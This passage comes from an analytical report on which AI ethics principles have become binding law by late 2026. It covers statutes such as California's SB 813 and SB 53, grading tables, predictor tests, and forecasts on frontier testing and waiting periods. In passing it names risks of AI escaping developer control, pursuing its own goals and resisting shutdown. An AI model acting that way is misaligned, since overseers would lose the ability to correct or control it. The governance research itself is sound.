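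Both sides seem to be right, but about different places. The Commission reads the documents and can impose large fines, so a missing or careless assessment is a legal risk. In Canada, a careless assessment had no visible consequences. Paperwork is therefore most useful where an authority has the staff to read it and a reason to act on what it finds.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, shows why graders should read the statute. The law expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), although Mills described it as a compliance requirement. GovBuddy's summary on the same page is out of date. It describes a new state commission that was in an earlier version, according to an analysis for the California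 State Assembly, but is not in the final law.

Most of the law's duties fall on the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 2028 it must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending them if they misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. It must also hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Designated verifiers must report on their methods and funding every year.

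The statute defines an audit as a check of the internal controls and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. But to be designated, a verifier must have shown that it can assess the risks of an AI system or model itself. The agency's criteria will largely determine whether verifiers audit companies' processes or their AI systems in practice.

The law may have its greatest effect in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from AI, the fact that an audit was done under the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite the audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the injured person could reply that the audit had missed the problem. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an automated summary, suggests that an earlier version might have protected certified developers from liability, which would have given them a much stronger reason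 to seek certification.

On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls that bill a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers have no duty under SB 813, so independent verification in California is at grade 1, although the agency's own duties are at grade 2. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers starting in 2028.

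### Grades as of December 2026

Contracts have made binding a few checklist items that few or no statutes cover. They are weaker than statutes in that usually only the buyer can enforce them. Someone harmed by biased software normally cannot sue the vendor for breaking its contract with a government department, and the department may prefer to keep a product it relies on rather than enforce the contract.

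| Item | Main rule | Grade | Does it bind firms only by contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | OMB's December 2025 memorandum | 3 | Yes; language models that federal agencies buy |
| Truthful answers | OMB's December 2025 memorandum | 3 | Mostly; consumer law already covers some false claims |
| Buyer's right to test the software | Canada's directive | 3 | Yes; proprietary systems that federal departments use for decisions |
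| Certified management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | 1, or 3 where a contract requires it | Yes |
| Independent audit | Digital Services Act | 3, or 4 if we count reports by private auditors | No; very large platforms and search engines |

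## Testing what predicted which items became binding

Fairness is on almost every list of AI principles, yet most duties on biased data and error rates do not apply yet. Far fewer lists cover loss of human control over AI, but rules on that risk are already in force. There are seven common explanations for such results: how common an item is, whether older law offers a model, whether the item calls for a procedure, whether it has visible victims, whether companies already do it, whether it is cheap to carry out, and whether an agency is in charge. Each sounds plausible on its own, so they need testing against the same items.

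### Both lists in one table

Bossmann's nine issues and the thirteen O'Reilly questions make 22 items, but some are duplicates. The three consent questions count as one item here. Bossmann's "racist robots" and the O'Reilly question on fairness across user groups also count as one, as do Bossmann's security issue and the O'Reilly question on attacks and abuse. That leaves 18 items.

Other mergers would be defensible. Evil genies and the singularity are separate dangers, but the grades for both depend on California's SB 53. The grades for the two questions on training data and sources of bias both depend on Article 10 of the AI Act.

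The table gives each item two grades. The highest grade counts any rule, including an order against one company, while the general grade counts only rules that apply to a whole industry or place.

| Item | O'Reilly no. | Bossmann no. | Highest grade | General grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 5, 6, 7 | | 4 | 4 |
| Data security | 13 | | 4 | 4 |
| Redress | 8 | | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness across groups | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
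| Attacks and abuse | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Humanity | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unemployment | | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evil genies | | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Singularity | | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Error rates by group | 11 | | 4 | 2 |
| Drift | 12 | | 4 | 2 |
| Artificial stupidity | | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Representative training data | 2 | | 2 | 2 |
| Sources of bias | 3 | | 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown | 9 | | 2 | 2 |
| Team diversity | 4 | | 1 | 1 |
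| Inequality | | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot rights | | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the 18 items are in force by the general grade (a grade of 3 or 4). Without the mergers, 13 of 22 would be, so merging lowers the share from 59% to 50%. The even split is convenient for a test, because tossing a coin for each item would get about nine right.

### Coding the seven predictors

A predictor's answer counts as a hit if it is yes for an item in force or no for an item that is not. As far as possible, the answers should be based on the item's wording and the situation before the rule, because the text of the final law would reveal the result.

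- **Common:** the item's theme appears in at least half of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted.
- **Template:** older law already used the concept that the item needs.
- **Procedure:** the item, as worded, calls for someone to do or write something, whatever the result.
- **Victim:** published cases show particular people harmed by the problem.
- **Practice:** leading companies were already doing it, or had the tools to.
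- **Cheap:** a company could comply without giving up much revenue or redesigning its product.
- **Agency:** an existing authority already dealt with that kind of harm.

DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world* pairs the questions in deon with real examples, so it is a useful outside check on the victim column. Every O'Reilly question has a rough counterpart in deon, so the column has a yes for all of them.

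| Item | In force | Common | Template | Procedure | Victim | Practice | Cheap | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Redress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fairness across groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks and abuse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
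| Humanity | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Unemployment | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Evil genies | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Singularity | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Error rates by group | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial stupidity | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
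| Representative training data | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of bias | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team diversity | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inequality | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Robot rights | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Hits out of 18** | | **7** | **12** | **10** | **9** | **8** | **5** | **7** |

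Only the legal template does clearly better than a coin.

### What each predictor gets wrong

Frequency has 7 hits and 11 misses. It fails mainly because the fairness theme is so broad that it includes biased data, team diversity and the distribution of wealth, none of which has a general rule in force. Well-being is an even better counterexample, though it is on neither short list. *Where Law and Ethics Meet* (Martin and Schmidt, 2023) compared six prominent ethics guidelines with five legal or political texts, including the proposed AI Act. The main guidelines shared the principles of well-being and doing good, but the legal proposals did not turn either into something a company could carry out. Martin and Schmidt wondered whether this was because well-being is hard to measure or is not a proper subject for law. They also warned that counting keywords can mislead readers about what matters,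 since many principles are only means to others.

Whether an item had an existing legal template correctly predicted whether it became binding in 12 cases and failed in 6. Discrimination law already had a test for selection rates, which New York turned into a yearly audit, but it had no equally settled test for error rates. The best counterexample is the singularity, because no older body of law dealt with software escaping its developer's control, yet large developers in California must now publish how they manage that risk. Inequality is the opposite kind of miss. Tax law is an obvious template, but no legislature has used it to impose a special duty on AI wealth.

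Procedural wording correctly predicted whether an item became binding in 10 cases and failed in 8. Unemployment is one of the failures. Bossmann's concern was what would happen to people after the end of jobs, which is not a procedure, but New York turned it into a checkbox. The items on the singularity and evil genies likewise became duties to assess and publish. All six items whose general rule is newer than the two lists came into force mainly as procedural duties. An item's wording is therefore a poor guide to whether it becomes binding, but a new rule will probably be procedural.

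The visible-victims predictor has 9 hits and 9 misses. Nearly every item on the O'Reilly checklist has had victims, so the predictor cannot separate the items that became binding from those that didn't. Error rates are the clearest counterexample, since the Rite Aid case had victims but there is still no general limit on unequal errors. Victims may have more effect on how quickly a rule is adopted than on whether it is adopted. Legislators adopted the European ban on sexual deepfakes about six months after the Grok scandal. In the spring of 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) counted 13 states that had enacted or substantially updated AI laws since its previous newsletter. The subjects included companion chatbots, deepfakes and health insurance, where the victims are fairly easy to picture.

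Prior company practice correctly predicted the outcome for 8 items and got 10 wrong. It explains well why frontier safety frameworks became binding, but not why California dropped the shutdown requirement, since developers could already switch off models on their own servers.

Low cost was the worst predictor, with 5 hits and 13 misses. Listing possible attacks or testing data for bias costs much less than getting valid consent from millions of people, yet the consent rule has applied since 2018. This doesn't show that expense helps an item become law. The cheap tests for biased data mostly ended up in the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU postponed as a package. Concerns that are expensive to address, such as unemployment, became binding only after legislators had reduced them to cheap disclosure requirements.

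Whether an agency was in charge predicted the outcome correctly for 7 items and incorrectly for 11. Team diversity is the simplest counterexample, because equality agencies have existed for decades and it still did not become binding. The predictor would fit almost every item if it were changed to whether an authority was ready to enforce the rule on the day it was due to start, but that is nearly the same as whether the rule is in force.

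### How much the 12 hits are worth

Flipping a fair coin would get 12 or more of 18 right about 12% of the time. If all seven predictors were no better than a coin flip and independent of each other, at least one would reach 12 about 59% of the time, so the template's score could easily be luck.

Three of the template's correct predictions were also too easy, because the GDPR's rules on consent, data security and redress are older than both lists. Without those three items, the template gets 9 of 15 right, the same score as predicting that no item would become binding. None of the other six does better.

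The score also depends on a few coding decisions. If discrimination law counts as a template for all the fairness items, the template's score drops from 12 hits to 8. If emergency stops on machinery count as shutdown, and a strict grader puts the singularity at 1, the score rises to 14. Both changes are reasonable on the existing evidence.

The predictors are also hard to separate from one another. Every item with a template also has an agency, because a body of law usually comes with someone to enforce it. The two columns match on 13 of the 18 items. Distinguishing them would require more cases like team diversity, which has an agency but no suitable legal concept.

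The predictors came from people who already knew many of the results. A fairer test would set the definitions first and then apply them to randomly chosen older lists, with graders who do not know which explanation the researcher prefers. Adding those lists would also enlarge the small sample, but even a hundred items would contain fewer than a hundred independent cases, because one large statute can change dozens of grades at once.

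A somewhat firmer pattern is that all seven items whose highest grade is 4 reached that grade through laws that are not specific to AI, such as the GDPR and American consumer protection law. This suggests that templates matter for enforcement, although older laws have also had more time to produce cases.

### What 684 federal documents mention

Larger studies avoid the tiny-sample problem but measure something else. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. For each of 24 risks, a language model recorded whether the document ignored the risk, mentioned it briefly or described measures against it in detail.

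| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Documents with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 |
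| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The sample mixes enacted laws with bills that never passed, and a short bill counts as much as a major executive order. It therefore measures what federal officials and legislators paid attention to, not what anyone has to do. It also omits state laws and most general laws that affect AI without mentioning it. The study acknowledges that a risk the documents hardly mention may still be well regulated.

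The document figures support frequency as a predictor more than the 18 items do. The MIT database of risk lists uses the same categories as the federal figures, so the two can be compared directly. Discrimination appears in 63% of the documents in the MIT database and 13% of the federal ones. For privacy the figures are 59% and 27%, for AI pursuing its own goals 48% and 6%, and for AI welfare 3% and zero. The risks rank in nearly the same order in both sets. Being common on lists may help a risk get official attention without doing much to make it binding.

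Hung and colleagues favour the template explanation. They suggest that risks which fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security, get more mentions and probably more practical detail. Gaps tend to occur where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Their data support the claim about mentions better than the claim about detail. Only 22% of the documents that mention attacks on AI systems go into detail about them, and only 26% of those that mention privacy do. The share is 43% for discrimination, which gets far fewer mentions.

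Their results for finance show that a strong template can make a new AI duty unnecessary as well as easy to write. In a separate survey of 272 experts, the median respondent rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the federal documents mention the sector. Finance was already heavily regulated, so legislators may have seen less need for new rules on AI.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code the documents after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository found a similar pattern across about 1,000 documents, but warned that the model tends to find coverage of a risk wherever a text uses governance language. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, says a systematic validation is still under way. The appendix to the federal study also swaps the descriptions of fraud and weapons, so it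 is safer not to rely on the counts for those two risks.

### One scorer and 21 instruments

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) tried to measure force more directly by scoring 21 laws, declarations, standards and company policies on 29 risks. Each text got 0 for a risk it did not address, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

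Franklin then grouped the risks into eight categories, which gives 168 combinations of instrument and category. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% (three or four combinations) scored 3. Nearly all the combinations that scored 3 came from the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Alignment and control had the highest average score, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

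These averages make the situation look worse than it is. A company's safety policy cannot impose penalties on anyone else, so it could hardly score 3, and including more such policies lowers the share of 3s without weakening any law. A law on online platforms also gets a 0 for every risk it was never meant to cover. People are protected if one law deals with a risk well, even if the other 20 instruments ignore it. On the other hand, Franklin counted the AI Act's checks on high-risk systems as enforceable in April 2026, before they applied. They would get grade 2 on the scale used for the 18 items.

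Franklin concluded that governance depends more on what institutions can already do than on the size of the risk. Safety testing and documentation get attention because AI companies already do them, while addressing job losses would require labour ministries and schools to act together. The company policies support this most strongly. Anthropic's scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act, but only 0.3 on economic risks. However, company policies can be expected to cover what companies do, so a fair test of this explanation should leave them out.

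Franklin was the only scorer. The scores and the excerpts behind them are public, so a second person could repeat the scoring and measure how often their scores agree with Franklin's.

### How soft law is supposed to harden

Several theories try to explain how voluntary norms become law, and they make different predictions.

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described soft law as useful in its own right and sometimes as a step towards hard law. Dominic Ricottone's wiki summarizes their 2000 article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, as distinguishing three features of a rule: how binding it is, how precise it is, and whether someone has authority to interpret and implement it. Governments can agree on a soft version while still uncertain, learn from it, and tighten it later. For example, voluntary standards from 1985 and 1987 on trade in hazardous chemicals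 led to a binding convention in 1998.

This fits frontier AI well. Companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023, and California had a statute in force 30 months later. It fits companion chatbots less well, because legislators went almost straight to binding rules. It also does not predict when a step will not happen. The EU's expert group recommended diverse teams in 2019, and that item is still voluntary. The three features do help explain the AI Act's troubles. Its accuracy requirement is binding but imprecise, and the standards bodies that were supposed to make it precise were late.

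Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, replied that soft and hard law can also work against each other. The FTC's draft policy statement on state AI laws is an American example, since it would bind nobody but is meant to weaken binding rules.

Wagner (2018) was more suspicious, arguing in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that much of the talk about ethics gave governments and companies an easy alternative to regulation, and that "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation. The essay described a Google DeepMind employee who stressed how ethical the company was while avoiding responsibility for a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people. Wagner also predicted that the EU's ethics guidelines, then still in preparation, would become binding only if companies broke them often and publicly enough to make the Commission act.

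The ban on sexual deepfakes fits that prediction closely, but the AI Act as a whole does not. No single scandal led to the Act, and the Commission proposed it in 2021, two years after the guidelines came out. If ethics was an escape from regulation in Europe, it was only a brief one. Wagner's argument works better for team diversity and the environment, where the AI Act still offers mostly voluntary codes.

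Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, which has a shared aim, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and sanctions for people who ignore them. AI development had none of these to a comparable degree, so agreement on a word like "fairness" hid disagreements that would appear only when someone tried to apply it. If Mittelstadt is right, an item will stall until somebody turns it into a test.

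Error rates fit Mittelstadt's argument closely, because legislators have not decided which errors to equalise. The best evidence against the argument is data security. The GDPR requires only "appropriate" security, yet regulators have fined companies under that wording for years. They could do so because they had staff, powers and earlier cases to draw on, so institutions may sometimes make up for an imprecise rule.

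Mittelstadt also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, as countries license doctors. None of the laws on the 18 items requires such a license. New York comes closest by requiring large frontier developers to file a statement before operating there, but it does not test their competence.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies' practices shape the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without checking whether they worked. Her account predicts that AI laws will adopt companies' own documents as the standard.

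SB 53 fits Edelman's account better than any other law on the list, since a large developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to. California's SB 813, which lets a court consider a voluntary audit as evidence, could have the same effect. The account does not explain SB 53's whistleblower protections, which had little basis in company practice. It is also too early to know whether judges will defer to AI companies' documents, because hardly any cases have reached court.

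Finally, ethical norms may spread directly into national law without a treaty. The AI Act's articles on data, transparency and robustness cover subjects that engineers and researchers had raised in their principles years earlier. The Act also requires a full risk management system, but the ethics documents had said little about such procedures. This account predicts that legislators will take the subjects of new laws from lists and add the procedures themselves. That is roughly what happened to Bossmann's issues, though the account does not predict which subjects legislators will choose.

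More than one of these theories can be true at once. For example, Edelman and Mittelstadt can both be right about frontier AI if legislators copied company frameworks because nobody else had worked out what to test.

### Three demands of 2026

A better test is to predict rules that do not exist yet. Three demands from 2026 are specific enough for this. Two come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require frontier developers to undergo outside testing and to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The third is for rules on AI agents that deal with each other, such as one company's purchasing agent negotiating with another's sales agent.

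The 18 items give a rough starting point for forecasts. Leaving out the three that the GDPR already covered, six of 15 came into force in about ten years, or roughly 10% of the remaining items every two years. But five of those six came into force between March 2025 and January 2026, out of 14 that were not yet in force, which makes the rate for the past two years 36%. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a demand might give it a 10% to 36% chance of being in force somewhere by the end of 2028. The lower half of that range is safer, because the 18 grades include some loose matches and the forecasts below require close ones.

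| Demand | Rule in force in the EU or any part of the US by 31 December 2028 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | An independent body must test a frontier model itself, not just the developer's documents, before release | 35% |
| Waiting period | A developer must wait at least 30 days before using a much stronger model for AI research | 5% |
| Interacting agents | A statute sets a duty specifically for dealings between AI agents with different owners | 10% |

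Outside testing has the strongest case for becoming binding. Companies promised external tests in 2023, many safety laws already require independent checks of a product, and testing is a procedure. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk. The main reason for doubt is that legislators have repeatedly removed or weakened this kind of duty. California and New York both dropped audits from earlier bills, and the Illinois audit will mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework. A federal law could also stop the states from going further.

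A waiting period could be modeled on American merger law, which since 1976 has required companies planning large mergers to notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Anthropic also set a small precedent when it said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. But a wait would directly set back the strongest companies in a race, and no disclosure would achieve the same thing. If legislators follow their usual pattern, they will replace the wait with a duty to notify the government. That weaker rule has perhaps a 20% chance of being in force by the same date.

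Almost no groundwork exists so far for rules on interacting agents. Only nine of the 684 federal documents mention the risk, and Hung and colleagues note that the agents' contractual obligations and the responsibility for any harm are still poorly defined. Franklin found no instrument that dealt coherently even with single agents acting in the world. Ordinary contract law will settle some disputes without a new statute, which further lowers the chance of new rules. An accident with identifiable victims could change this quickly, since some of the deepfake and chatbot laws took only six to 20 months from a widely reported event to adoption. Such an accident before mid-2027 would justify raising the 10% estimate considerably.

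Three forecasts cannot settle much, but it would be informative if a waiting period were in force by the end of 2028 and outside testing were not, because the predictions based on company practice and on procedural form would both have been wrong.
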